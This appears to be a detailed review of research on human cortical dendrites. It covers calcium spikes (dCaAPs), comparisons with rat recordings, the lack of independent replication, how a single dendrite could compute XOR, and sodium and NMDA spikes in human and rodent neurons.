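In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) suggest that strong, sustained input puts the dendrite into depolarization block, where the voltage stays too high for it to produce separate spikes. Their simulations show how this state would affect the neuron's output. They cannot show why a dCaAP shrinks, because they use an equation from Gidon and colleagues that already makes each spike smaller when it starts from a higher voltage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation comes from a model and needs testing in real neurons.

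### The same cells in rats

Gidon and colleagues relied mainly on *Dendritic Spikes in Apical Dendrites of Neocortical Layer 2/3 Pyramidal Neurons* (Larkum, Waters and colleagues, 2007) to conclude that layer 2/3 dendrites are more excitable in humans than in rodents. Matthew Larkum was a leading author of both studies, and both recorded with paired pipettes on the soma and the apical dendrite, so a difference in basic technique is unlikely to explain the contrast.

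In the 2007 study, the team injected long steps of current into the dendrites of 36 rat cells. At threshold, the dendrite fired on its own in only three of them. In the rest, the soma fired first, even though the current entered at the dendrite. Gidon and colleagues write that such currents evoke at most one dendritic spike in rodents, but one of the three rat cells seems to have fired a second one when the current was slightly stronger. None of the rat cells produced the long trains of dendritic spikes that were common in human cells.

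Brief currents shaped like synaptic input worked better, typically making the rat dendrite fire before the soma when the pipette was more than about 170 µm from the soma. Larkum and colleagues subtracted the voltage that the current alone would have produced and found that the spikes averaged 20.7 mV in height and 2.6 ms in width (11 cells). Calcium entered the dendrite during these spikes, but the team thought that both sodium and calcium channels contributed, and compared the spikes with known dendritic sodium spikes.

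Rat layer 2/3 dendrites thus have calcium channels that can open during a spike. *Spread of dendritic excitation in layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons* (1999) reports that current injected into the dendrites of these cells could also evoke large calcium signals in living rats. The 2007 recordings show no sign that stronger input weakens the spike. In one cell, a current of 1.6 nanoamps set off a spike that stayed in the dendrite, while 2.2 nanoamps set off both a dendritic spike and an output spike.

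However, the studies differ in more than species. The rats were four to six weeks old, and their cells came from the touch cortex. The patients were between 15 and 68 years old, and most of their tissue came from the temporal lobe. The fluid around the slices contained 2 millimolar calcium in the rat experiments and 1 millimolar in the human ones.

Larkum and colleagues cite experiments on ferrets in which layer 2/3 cells fired repeated bursts only if the animal was more than four months old and the fluid contained about 1.2 millimolar calcium. They suggest that age and calcium might also explain why they saw no such bursting in their rats. These bursts are not dCaAPs, but age and calcium could also affect dendritic spikes. Recordings from adult rats in low-calcium fluid would show whether dCaAPs are really absent from rat layer 2/3 cells.

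Pipette position is a less likely explanation. The rat recordings were made 60 to 322 µm from the soma, while the human sites that produced dCaAPs were 323 µm away on average. But the rat somas were only about 421 µm below the surface, half as deep as the human ones, so many of the rat pipettes were just as far along the dendrite relative to its length.

Human dendrites may fire without the soma because they are more electrically isolated from it. In the rat cells, the length constant from dendrite to soma was 302 µm and the distance to the surface was shorter, so about 25% of a steady voltage change near the surface would reach the soma, compared with about 1% in the human cells. This calculation extends the curves beyond most of the recording sites, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, when little current escapes towards the soma, a given input raises the local voltage more, and the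 dendrite can reach its threshold before the soma does. In rats, Larkum and colleagues found that dendritic spikes stayed isolated from the soma more often in layer 2/3 than in layer 5. They thought this was partly because layer 2/3 dendrites are thin and so resist the flow of current along the branch.

### A similar spike in the rat hippocampus

A calcium spike in another part of the rat brain, the hippocampus, matches the dCaAP much more closely. In *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations*, Magó, Kis and colleagues (2021) recorded from the apical dendrites of CA3 pyramidal cells in healthy rats aged 7 to 12 weeks.

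Layer 2/3 dendrites produced two kinds of calcium spike. The first follows an output spike, keeps the voltage raised and can drive a burst, much like the calcium spike of layer 5 neurons. The second begins in the dendrite without a preceding output spike, rises gradually and triggers at most one output spike. Of 70 dendrites, 56% produced the first kind and 53% the second, with the 24% that produced both counted in each figure.

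Like the dCaAP, the dendritically initiated spike is largest near its threshold and shrinks as the current increases, with a decay constant of 0.47. At 1.5 times the threshold current it would have about 35% of its full height, compared with 28% for a dCaAP. In six of the 12 dendrites tested, a stronger current also made the spike less likely to trigger an output spike.

| | Human layer 2/3 (Gidon and colleagues) | Rat CA3, dendritically initiated (Magó and colleagues) | Rat layer 2/3, brief input (Larkum and colleagues) |
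|---|---|---|---|
| Mean height | 43.8 mV | 25.4 mV | 20.7 mV |
| Mean width at half height | 4.4 ms | 6.4 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Decay constant | 0.39 | 0.47 | not reported |
| Output spikes triggered | one at most | one at most | usually one at most, two with strong input |
| With sodium channels blocked | still occurs | still occurs, at about 30% of its height | not reported |

The two CA3 spikes have opposite effects on the neuron's output. After a dendritically initiated spike triggered an output spike, the voltage fell faster and further in the dendrite, and further at the soma, than after an ordinary output spike. This makes a second output spike less likely, so the dendritic spike prevents a burst.

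Magó and colleagues also did two experiments that the human study did not include. In the first, they used a laser to release glutamate at 20 neighbouring spines, which activated the synapses without injecting current through the pipette. This set off dendritically initiated spikes in five of ten dendrites. The equivalent experiment in human tissue would show whether synapses can trigger dCaAPs.

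In the second, TTX reduced the average spike height in 17 dendrites from 26.9 to 8.2 mV but did not change the slow start of the spike. Calcium channels therefore begin the spike, and sodium channels then make it much taller. Gidon and colleagues reported that dCaAPs survive TTX but did not report how much of their height they keep. Their experiment shows that the human spike can occur without sodium channels, but these channels may still normally enlarge it, as they do in CA3.

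Magó and colleagues argue that spikes of this kind did not evolve to support computations found only in humans. Their recordings support this well, since a rat cell produces a spike with nearly the same response to input. They also argue that epilepsy or its treatment is unlikely to cause the human spike, because healthy rats have a similar one. This second argument is less convincing, because a spike that is normal in the rat hippocampus could still be abnormal in human cortex. The cells from tumour patients are more direct evidence, though there are only four.

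The shape of the cell may matter as much as the species. CA3 dendrites with dendritically initiated spikes averaged 6.0 branch points between the pipette and the soma, compared with 4.2 in those with only the burst-driving kind, although the pipettes were about equally far from the soma. More branch points should isolate a dendrite more strongly. The team found no dendritically initiated spikes in 12 cells from the neighbouring region CA1, where the apical dendrite has a long main trunk. If isolation favours these spikes, human layer 2/3 cells might produce them because of their size and shape rather than because they have a type of channel that rats lack.

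Larkum noted that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, according to ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre that reported the discovery. The activity might be unusually complex in humans, unusually simple in rodents, or somewhere in between. Monkeys would be especially informative, because they have larger brains than rats and can provide tissue without epilepsy or tumours. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues' comparison of ten mammals included macaques and marmosets but covered only layer 5. A dCaAP in monkey layer 2/3 would suggest that rodents are the exception, or that the spike depends on cell size.

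### The replication record

As of late 2026, almost seven years after Gidon and colleagues reported the dCaAP, no other group appears to have reproduced it in human tissue. Several groups have since studied human layer 2/3 dendrites, but they have reported other kinds of signal or used experiments that could not have triggered a dCaAP.

Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) recorded NMDA spikes in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation*. Gooch and colleagues (2022) studied how human layer 2/3 dendrites spike and, according to Mahon, concluded that humans and rodents combine strong inputs in similar ways. Mahon contrasts this with the briefer calcium spikes of the 2020 study and writes that more research is needed into how human dendrites behave. The disagreement may come from differences in the cells or methods, so it does not refute the dCaAP, but it makes an independent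 test more important.

Szöts, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals*, imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of 43 human layer 2/3 cells from 34 patients, who had conditions such as tumours and hydrocephalus. This came closer to a test for dCaAPs, but they injected current only into the soma, to measure how much calcium enters the dendrites when an output spike travels back into them. A dCaAP begins in the dendrite, so failing to see one in these recordings is not evidence against dCaAPs.

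The same study does show that human dendrites have the calcium channels needed for a calcium spike. Blocking any one of four types of calcium channel with drugs reduced the calcium signal in the first 150 µm of the apical dendrite. Gidon and colleagues used cadmium, which blocks many types at once, so nobody yet knows which of them carries the dCaAP. Szöts and colleagues also found that the calcium signal from an output spike was largest 50 to 100 µm from the soma, much as in rodents.

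The original finding is unlikely to be due to chance, because dCaAPs appeared in 39 cells and two drugs had clear and opposite effects on them. A greater risk is that one laboratory's tissue, solutions or choice of cells produced the spikes or made them unusually common. Cells described as "layer 2/3" can differ a good deal, since the somas in the Szöts study were on average 396 µm below the surface, less than half as deep as those in the 2020 study. A second laboratory might therefore miss dCaAPs by recording from shallower cells or too close to the soma. A fair replication would use deep layer 2/3 cells, place the dendritic pipette about 300 µm or more from the soma, and repeat the recordings with different amounts of calcium in the fluid.

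Gidon and colleagues have published their traced neurons, the data behind their graphs, and their model of the BK mechanism. Other researchers can use these to check the analysis, but not the recordings. Even so, Hu and colleagues describe the calcium spike as a general property of human cortical dendrites, citing only the 2020 paper by Gidon and colleagues. The simulations in which a single dendrite computes XOR, including those of Li and colleagues, depend on the same recordings.

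## From the calcium spike to XOR: what the simulation shows

Gidon and colleagues argued that a human layer 2/3 dendrite can compute XOR ("exclusive or") because the dCaAP shrinks as its input grows. XOR takes two inputs, each 1 or 0, and outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. It became a standard test because perceptrons, the first artificial neural networks, failed it. According to the review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite*, perceptrons could compute AND, OR and NOT, but XOR required networks with more layers. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) reported that single dendritic compartments seemed able to solve a problem theorists had classed as unsolvable by single-neuron systems.

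The theorists' result was about a unit much simpler than a real neuron.

### Why a single threshold unit fails

The unit multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold Θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ Θ, and 0 otherwise

To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < Θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ Θ |
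| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ Θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < Θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2Θ. The first condition makes Θ positive, so 2Θ is larger than Θ, and w₁ + w₂ must be larger than Θ too. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights, even negative ones, can satisfy all four.

If the four input combinations are the corners of a square, the unit can only divide the square with one straight line and output 1 on one side of it. Functions that a line can divide in this way are called "linearly separable". AND and OR are linearly separable, but XOR is not, because its two 1s are at opposite corners.

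The proof assumes that the output stays on once the sum has passed the threshold. Without that assumption, the unit can compute XOR if both weights are 1 and it responds only when the sum is at least 1 but less than 2. One active input then gives a sum of 1 and an output of 1, while two give a sum of 2 and an output of 0. The review *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations*, written before the human recordings, lists this kind of rising and falling response as one way around the problem, but notes that nobody had described one experimentally. The other way is inhibition, which works if the neuron has more than one thresholding unit. The dCaAP supplied a measured example of the rising and falling response, which theorists had only assumed until then.

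### How the simulation works

Gidon and colleagues built a computer model with the shape of a real human layer 2/3 neuron. The soma had sodium and potassium channels, so it could fire output spikes, but the dendrites were passive except at one site on the apical dendrite, 550 µm from the soma. When the local voltage there crossed −36 mV, the program injected a pulse of current instead of simulating calcium channels. The pulse was shaped to give a spike about 50 mV tall at threshold, and the program then allowed no further spike for 200 ms.

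It multiplied the current in each pulse by a factor K that depends on the local voltage v:

K = exp( −(v − v_th) / (0.3 · (v_th − v_rest)) )

Here v_th is the threshold of −36 mV and v_rest is the resting voltage. With a resting voltage of −75 mV, which Li and colleagues used in the same equation, K is 1 at threshold, 0.43 at 10 mV above it and 0.18 at 20 mV above. The constant of 0.3 makes the spike shrink somewhat faster than it would with 0.39, the average measured in real dendrites.

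The team then gave the model two input pathways, X and Y. Each had 25 excitatory synapses on the same region of the apical dendrite, and each synapse was active 20 times per second. Another 100 excitatory synapses, scattered over the whole tree, supplied background activity. Either pathway alone triggered tall dCaAPs, but when both were active, the voltage stayed higher and the dCaAPs were much smaller.

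Adding 20 inhibitory synapses in the same region restored the tall dCaAPs, because inhibition lowered the voltage towards the range where K is large. Inhibition normally makes a neuron less active, but here it made the dendrite spike more strongly.

The spike shrinks by design in the equation for K, so the simulation's new result is that plausible numbers of synapses can move the dendrite from one side of the peak to the other.

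### The same dendrite can compute AND

The measured response is enough to work out what the dendrite computes for different inputs. With the total input I in multiples of the rheobase, or threshold current, the curve from the recordings gives a spike height in millivolts of

A = 43.8 · e^(−(I − 1)/0.39) for I ≥ 1, and 0 for I < 1

If X and Y each supply an input of 1.0, either one alone triggers a spike of 43.8 mV. Together they supply 2.0, and the spike is only 3.4 mV, so the dendrite computes XOR. If each supplies 0.6, neither alone triggers a spike, but together they supply 1.2 and trigger a spike of 26 mV, so the dendrite computes AND.

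A spike of 3.4 mV is small but not zero, so calling the result XOR requires a cut-off. The table counts a spike as an output of 1 if it is at least 20 mV tall:

| Strength of each input | Spike with one input | Spike with both | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | none | always 0 |
| 0.6 | none | 26.2 mV | AND |
| 0.8 | none | 9.4 mV | always 0 |
| 1.0 | 43.8 mV | 3.4 mV | XOR |
| 1.2 | 26.2 mV | 1.2 mV | XOR |
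| 1.5 | 12.2 mV | 0.3 mV | always 0 |

With this cut-off, the dendrite computes XOR only if each input is between 1.0 and about 1.31 times the rheobase. A cut-off of 10 mV would raise the upper limit to about 1.58. The example assumes that the two inputs add linearly, whereas inputs from real synapses close together add up to somewhat less. This hardly matters for XOR, because even if two inputs of 1.0 added up to 1.6, the spike would still be only 9.4 mV tall.

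Background activity also changes the function. With a steady background of 0.4, a dendrite receiving inputs of 0.6 computes XOR instead of AND. One input brings the total to 1.0 and gives a full spike, while two bring it to 1.6 and give a spike of 9.4 mV. Inhibition can do the reverse. If it cancels 0.8 of the 2.0 supplied by two strong inputs, the total falls to 1.2 and the spike recovers to 26 mV.

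In larger models, the function also depends on the strength of the input. Soursou (2019) varied the number and type of synapses in *Anti-coincidence detection in the dendrites of human layer 2/3 neocortical neurons*, a thesis from the laboratory that worked on the original model. The dendrite produced all the logical operations tested, but the soma produced only the non-negative ones. Li and colleagues found that the soma fired when 140 synapses were each active 10 times per second, but stopped firing when each was active 40 times per second.

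A dendrite that can switch between functions could be useful, but a neuron that relies on XOR must keep its inputs within a narrow range. It is not obvious how its synapses would reach the right strengths. Legenstein and Maass point out in *Branch-specific plasticity enables self-organization of nonlinear computation in single neurons* that most theories of synaptic learning use neuron models without nonlinear dendrites.

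### Nobody has tested XOR in a real dendrite

A test of XOR requires activating two groups of synapses separately and then together, but Gidon and colleagues instead used current from a pipette. The modelling laboratory's account, *Dendritic action potentials and computation in Human Layer 2/3 Neurons*, correctly attributes the XOR result to computational modelling. Later papers have been less accurate. For example, *Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* (2025), which reproduces the dCaAP's XOR with an electronic switch, describes the relevant parts of its truth table as demonstrated in biological neurons.

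Real synapses might produce a different result, depending on their timing. Li and colleagues simulated XOR in models of three human layer 2/3 cells. When each synapse was active at its own random times, the XOR pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs in every condition they repeated. It failed completely when all the synapses in a pathway were active at the same instant, because the voltage fell back too soon for the spike to be suppressed. XOR in this model therefore requires sustained input rather than brief, synchronized signals. The recordings suggest that the input need not last very long, since brief pulses of current also produced smaller dCaAPs as they got stronger.

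### How much of the XOR reaches the soma?

In the main simulation, the dCaAP site was too far from the soma for its spikes to make the soma fire, so the result of the XOR would not reach other neurons. The measured length constant of 195 µm implies that about 6% of a steady voltage change would remain after 550 µm. A steady change of 50 mV would shrink to about 3 mV, and a brief spike of the same size would shrink more. Gidon and colleagues propose from their results that the apical dendrite computes XOR, the soma computes AND or OR on its inputs, and the thin basal and tuft branches compute AND through NMDA spikes.

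The team also ran a version with the dCaAP site 287 µm from the soma and 35 synapses in each pathway. The soma fired 1.7 times per second with one pathway active and 0.54 times with both. Adding 35 inhibitory synapses far out on the apical dendrite restored the rate to 1.5. With one pathway active and 35 inhibitory synapses on the basal dendrites, the dCaAPs kept their full height but the soma fired only 0.25 times per second. So the location of inhibition determines whether it increases or reduces the cell's output.

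This is a graded XOR, and another neuron would need time to distinguish one active pathway from two. If the output spikes came at random moments, the soma would stay silent in 18% of one-second periods with one pathway active, and would fire at least once in 42% of those with both active. The result also depends on favourable settings. The simulated dCaAPs were about 60 mV tall, whereas the measured average was 43.8 mV. The model's membrane capacitance was 0.45 µF/cm², about half of what Oláh and colleagues later measured in patches of human membrane, and low capacitance helps brief dendritic spikes reach the soma.

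In *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2024) measured how much of the XOR information passes through the model neuron. They ran the published model for 100 simulated seconds and changed the combination of active pathways every 250 ms. For a perfect XOR with random inputs, the two inputs together give 1 bit of information about the output, while either one alone gives none. In the version with the closer site, the two pathways together gave 0.56 bits about the dendrite's output, and neither alone gave a detectable amount. For the link from the dendrite to the soma, they measured only 0.04 bits.

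That last figure may be too pessimistic. The measure takes the lowest value found under several ways of controlling for the other variables. In addition, a soma that fires fewer than two spikes per second is silent in most 250 ms windows, whatever the dendrite does. But Kořenek and colleagues report that the soma followed the XOR pattern less accurately than the dendrite because transmission between them was noisy.

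Li and colleagues obtained a much cleaner XOR at the soma. In their model, strong input holds the dendrite at a high voltage, which spreads to the soma and keeps it too depolarized to fire. Gidon and colleagues instead attribute the soma's silence under strong input to dendritic spikes too small to make it fire. An electrode in the soma could distinguish the two explanations, because the voltage there should be high and steady in the first case and below the firing threshold in the second.

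The recordings make it doubtful that a high voltage in the dendrite could block the soma by itself. In the cells whose dCaAPs never triggered an output spike, the pipettes were 335 µm from the soma on average. If the dendrite stayed 55 mV above rest at that distance, the voltage at the soma would rise by only about 10 mV. Synapses spread over the whole dendritic tree would have a larger effect, because some of them are close to the soma. Li and colleagues also found XOR with inputs to the basal dendrites, but Gidon and colleagues had recorded dCaAPs only from apical ones.

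### Other ways for one neuron to compute XOR

Theorists had made single model neurons compute XOR long before anyone recorded a dCaAP. Zador, Claiborne and Brown did so in the early 1990s in *Nonlinear Pattern Separation in Single Hippocampal Neurons with Active Dendritic Membrane*, using a detailed model of a hippocampal CA1 cell. They placed calcium channels at a branch point together with potassium channels that open when calcium builds up. Moderate input made the soma fire, but strong input let in enough calcium to open the potassium channels, which prevented firing. The cell fired only when between about 10 and 80 synapses were active, and was most likely to fire with about 35.

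Excitatory synapses alone produced a noisy XOR at the soma. The mechanism closely resembles the one Gidon and colleagues later proposed for the dCaAP, in which calcium also helps to open potassium channels. The XOR worked even though all the synapses in a pathway were active together, in five quick volleys, so the failure Li and colleagues found with synchronous input doesn't apply to every XOR of this type. The main weakness, as Zador and colleagues acknowledged, was that nobody had shown that the two kinds of channel occur together in such a patch.

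Another approach uses collisions between spikes. Two spikes that meet head-on can cancel out, because each runs into membrane that the other has just passed through, which needs time to recover before it can fire again. Fromherz and Gaede (1993), in *Exclusive-OR function of single arborized neuron*, designed four branched model neurons that compute XOR with only excitatory synapses. *XOR at a Single Vertex* (2010) simulated a single junction between dendrites that lets one pulse through but blocks two that arrive together.

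A neuron can also compute XOR with ordinary thresholds if it has two separate dendritic subunits and some inhibition. Let X excite the first subunit and inhibit the second, and let Y do the opposite:

- the first subunit is active if x − y ≥ 1, which happens only when X is on and Y is off
- the second subunit is active if y − x ≥ 1, which happens only when Y is on and X is off
- the soma fires if at least one subunit is active

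Rodent pyramidal neurons have the necessary parts, because their branches can produce separate dendritic spikes and receive inhibitory synapses. This does not show that they are wired this way, but nobody has shown that human neurons receive the inputs needed for a dCaAP-based XOR either.

Inhibition is essential to the two-subunit version. In *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) proved that if all the synapses are excitatory and no subunit responds less when its input grows, adding an input cannot turn the output off. XOR requires the second input to do that, so it is impossible under those conditions, however many subunits there are.

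Other functions that a single threshold unit cannot compute remain possible. One example is "A and B, or C and D", which could signal that two features belong to the same object. To fire for A with B and for C with D, a single threshold unit would need w_A + w_B ≥ Θ and w_C + w_D ≥ Θ, so its four weights would have to total at least 2Θ. But it must not fire for A with C or for B with D, which requires the same weights to total less than 2Θ. A neuron with two spiking branches can compute this function if one branch detects A with B and the other detects C with D.

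Dendritic spikes aren't always necessary either. Cazé and colleagues found that a passive branch can be enough if its response levels off as more synapses become active. Adding one such branch to a threshold neuron with four inputs let it compute three more types of function. They also simulated an inhibitory cell from the cerebellum with passive dendrites. It fired more often when its inputs were spread over two branches than when they were on one, thereby approximating a function that no single threshold unit can compute.

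The calculation that produces XOR in a human dendrite also produces it for a similar calcium spike that Magó and colleagues found in the rat hippocampus. With the height and decay constant they measured, one input of 1.0 gives a spike of 25.4 mV, while two such inputs together give 3.0 mV. Shapira and colleagues write that dCaAPs give human layer 2/3 neurons network-like abilities beyond those of their rat counterparts, which lack this current. That may be true of this mechanism in this type of cell, but it doesn't mean that only human neurons can compute XOR.

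### A small amount of computation

XOR shows that a neuron can do something that one threshold unit cannot, but it says little about how much the neuron computes. Two artificial units are enough for XOR. The first detects when both inputs are on, and the second adds the two inputs and subtracts twice the first unit's output:

h = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

output = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2h ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

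A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two on-off inputs. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite, which gives 1 when the inputs are equal. With more inputs, the share of functions it can't compute is much larger, and a dCaAP doesn't make all of them computable. If each of ten pathways supplies an input of 1.0 when active, the dendrite gives a tall spike when exactly one is active. It can't compute whether the number of active pathways is odd, which is the usual extension of XOR to more inputs, because three active pathways suppress the spike just as two do.

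Simulating this response takes only slightly more computation than simulating an ordinary threshold unit. In both cases, the program multiplies the inputs by their weights and adds them up. The dCaAP version then checks the sum against an upper limit as well as a lower one, which adds one comparison whether the dendrite has two inputs or thousands. A program that also reproduces the height of the spike has to calculate an exponential, but only once per spike.

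Simulating a neuron would take more computation if it had many sites that could produce dCaAPs independently. Gidon and colleagues put only one such site in their model, and their recordings, made with one or two pipettes on the dendrite, don't show how many a real cell has.

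## Sodium and NMDA spikes: where human and rodent dendrites agree and differ

Only one laboratory has reported the dCaAP, the calcium spike behind the XOR result, in human tissue. Other groups have found sodium and NMDA spikes in human layer 2/3 cells, which rodent dendrites also produce. These groups disagree about how similar human and rodent dendrites are, partly because they studied different spikes on different branches.

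### Sodium spikes in the apical dendrite

*High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (Gooch, Bluett and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from the soma and apical dendrite of cells in the temporal cortex of humans and rats. In both species, excitatory input to the dendrite set off sodium spikes over a wide range of inputs, and the spikes reliably travelled to the soma. This comparison between species is more direct than the one for the dCaAP, because Gidon and colleagues compared their human cells with rat recordings published 13 years earlier.

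Mahon reports that, in the study by Gooch and colleagues, synaptic signals also lost voltage passively with distance in much the same way in both species. Signals from the far ends of human dendrites still lose more because they have further to travel. A sodium spike can make up for some of this loss because channels along the dendrite renew the spike as it travels.

Gooch and colleagues think the important difference in humans is the larger, more branched apical tree, which gives sodium spikes more places to start. In Neuroscience News' *New Window Into Brain's Computational Function*, a University of Queensland announcement, Helen Gooch suggests this may add to the brain's processing power. If a spike from any of these places can make the soma fire, the neuron works like an OR gate with many detectors. It can respond to more combinations of inputs than a rat neuron, but its output doesn't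 show which combination it detected.

### Why two groups emphasize different spikes

Gooch and colleagues and Gidon and colleagues both recorded from the apical dendrites of human layer 2/3 cells. In their 2022 abstract, Gooch and colleagues attribute the dendritic spikes to sodium channels and do not mention the calcium-mediated dendritic action potentials (dCaAPs) that Gidon and colleagues described. They found that sodium spikes reliably drove the neuron's output, whereas Gidon and colleagues found that dCaAPs often stayed in the dendrite and did not reach the soma.

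The shape of the injected current may explain some of this. Sodium channels open quickly but soon shut if the voltage stays high, whereas many calcium channels pass current for longer, so brief inputs should favour sodium spikes and long ones calcium spikes. Gidon and colleagues relied mainly on long, steady currents, while Gooch and colleagues used currents that imitated synaptic signals in at least some experiments. However, Gidon and colleagues also evoked dCaAPs with a briefer pulse, though even that pulse took tens of milliseconds to rise and fade.

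Some of the spikes could also be mixtures of sodium and calcium spikes, because Gidon and colleagues did not establish whether sodium channels normally enlarge the dCaAP, as they do the similar spike in the rat hippocampus. An experimenter could test for mixed spikes in human neurons by applying sodium and calcium blockers in turn to the same dendrite, with both brief and long currents.

XOR requires a second input to turn the response off, which won't happen if the sodium spike persists over a wide range of inputs.

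### NMDA spikes in human and mouse cells

Testa-Silva and colleagues looked for NMDA spikes in basal dendrites and in oblique dendrites, the side branches of the apical trunk. They recorded at the soma and stimulated a branch about 150 µm away. In one experiment, they used a small electric current to push glutamate out of a pipette beside the branch. As they increased the current, the voltage at the soma sometimes rose steeply instead of linearly. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors removed the steep rise, which identified it as an NMDA spike. Three of nine human cells produced one. They did not repeat this experiment in mice, though they had used the method successfully in rodents before.

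In another experiment, electric pulses made the axons near the branch release their own glutamate. Two of eight human cells produced NMDA spikes, compared with 11 of 15 mouse cells. The difference is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04), but p would have been 0.18 if one more human cell had spiked. The team stimulated 18 human cells this way but could analyse only the eight that it recorded both before and after applying the drug.

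The team's criteria for identifying spikes could also have made them harder to detect in human cells. A response had to be large and steep at the soma, where input resistance averaged 36 megaohms in human cells and 88 in mouse cells. The same current arriving from a branch would therefore raise the voltage less than half as much in a human cell. However, in the glutamate experiment, blocking NMDA receptors had no significant effect on the human cells the team had classed as not spiking. This suggests that the criteria did not miss many NMDA spikes, though the evidence comes from only six cells.

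A different mix of receptors doesn't seem to be the cause. Glutamate also opens AMPA receptors, which pass current without needing the voltage to rise first. At weak stimulation, NMDA and AMPA receptors contributed in similar proportions in both species.

### Why a wider branch needs more synapses

Testa-Silva and colleagues then simulated one traced human neuron and one traced mouse neuron. About 150 µm from the soma, the basal dendrites averaged 1.34 µm in diameter in the human model and 0.72 µm in the mouse model. When the team activated increasing numbers of synapses on a 10 µm stretch of branch, the human model needed about twice as many as the mouse model to produce an NMDA spike.

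To find the reason, they built a simpler model with a soma and a single branch, and changed one property at a time. Diameter had a much larger effect than length, membrane resistance, capacitance or resting voltage. Widening the branch from 0.75 to 1.25 µm roughly doubled the synaptic input needed.

An NMDA spike depends on feedback between voltage and current. In the simulations, the fraction of NMDA receptors free of magnesium at a voltage V, in millivolts, was

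B(V) = 1 / (1 + (0.7/3.57) · e^(−0.08V))

This gives about 3% at −65 mV, 17% at −40 mV and 51% at −20 mV. While the feedback builds, current also drains from the branch into the rest of the cell. The spike starts only once the synapses have raised the voltage enough for the feedback to outpace this drain.

How much current that takes depends on the local input resistance. On a short branch, most of the current escapes along the inside of the branch to the soma, so the resistance is approximately

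R_local ≈ R_soma + 4RᵢL / (πd²)

L is the distance to the soma, and d and Rᵢ are again the diameter and internal resistivity of the branch. The second term is the resistance of the path along the branch. It falls with the square of the diameter, because a wider branch gives the current a larger cross-section to flow through. These are the values for the simpler model, with the synapses 150 µm from the soma:

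| Branch diameter | Resistance along the branch | Resistance at the soma | Local input resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 µm | 509 MΩ | 118 MΩ | 627 MΩ |
| 1.25 µm | 183 MΩ | 118 MΩ | 301 MΩ |

The wider branch needs about 2.1 times as much current to reach the same voltage, and so about 2.1 times as many synapses of equal strength. This rough calculation ignores leakage through the membrane but agrees well with the simulation. It also explains why synapses further from the soma can trigger an NMDA spike more easily, because the longer path to the soma makes the local resistance higher. In the simulations of traced cells, the number of synapses needed fell towards the tips of the branches in both species, and so did the difference between the species.

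The same formula gives a ratio of more than three for the two traced cells, while the simulation showed a twofold difference. But the human model rested at −65 mV and the mouse model at −75 mV, so the human branch started 10 mV closer to threshold, which partly offset the effect of its width.

The explanation is sound, but the diameters come from only one cell of each species, and different laboratories traced the two cells. As Tore and colleagues note, human dendrites are thicker than mouse dendrites only near the soma, so width may make little difference on the outer branches.

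The simulations also gave synapses the same strength in both species. Eyal and colleagues' estimates in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* imply that human synapses are about three times as strong as the simulated ones. If mouse synapses are weaker than human ones, a human branch might need no more synapses than a mouse branch to reach threshold. Eyal and colleagues' human models also assume that NMDA receptors respond steeply to voltage, but changing this steepness had little effect on the threshold in Testa-Silva and colleagues' simulations.

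In the team's recordings, stronger synapses did not compensate for wider branches enough to make NMDA spikes as common in human dendrites as in mouse dendrites. The electric pulses activated an unknown number of synapses, so these recordings can't show how many a human branch needs to produce an NMDA spike.

### The threshold falls with distance from the trunk

A more precise way of stimulating synapses produced different results. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, used a laser to release glutamate at chosen spines. After measuring the response to each spine separately, Yoon activated groups of them almost simultaneously, up to 20–35 spines along 30–50 µm of branch, and calculated

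gain = measured voltage / sum of the separate voltages

A gain above 1 means that the inputs together produced a larger response than the sum of their separate responses. Yoon found such responses in basal, oblique and tuft dendrites, with the slow time course typical of NMDA receptors, and concluded that all human layer 2/3 dendrites can produce them.

Yoon defined the threshold as the sum of the synapses' separate voltages, measured at the soma, at which calcium first entered the branch. The threshold fell roughly linearly with the synapses' distance from the apical trunk, with a similar slope for basal, oblique and tuft dendrites. Distance from the soma predicted the threshold much less well.

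The threshold measured at the soma can be lower for a distant branch even if that branch needs the same local voltage as a nearer one, because more of the voltage is lost on the way. For example, if every branch needs a local rise of 20 mV, the voltage at the soma rises by 10 mV when half is lost and by only 5 mV when three quarters is lost. A distant branch can therefore start an NMDA spike while the soma is still far from firing. When the inputs are close to the trunk, the soma may fire before the branch reaches its threshold, which would hide any local spike. Yoon argues that this could explain why earlier studies of mouse layer 5 cells found that inputs to oblique dendrites simply added up, since some of those inputs were within 50 µm of the trunk.

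Yoon found that signals from the tuft were no smaller at the soma than signals from basal dendrites equally far from the trunk, even though tuft signals also have to travel down the trunk. Yoon suggests that little voltage is lost along the trunk, but Gidon and colleagues measured a steep loss there, in cells at about the same depth. Differences between patients could account for some of the conflict, because nearly all the signals from the far tuft came from people with epilepsy, whose cells had higher thresholds.

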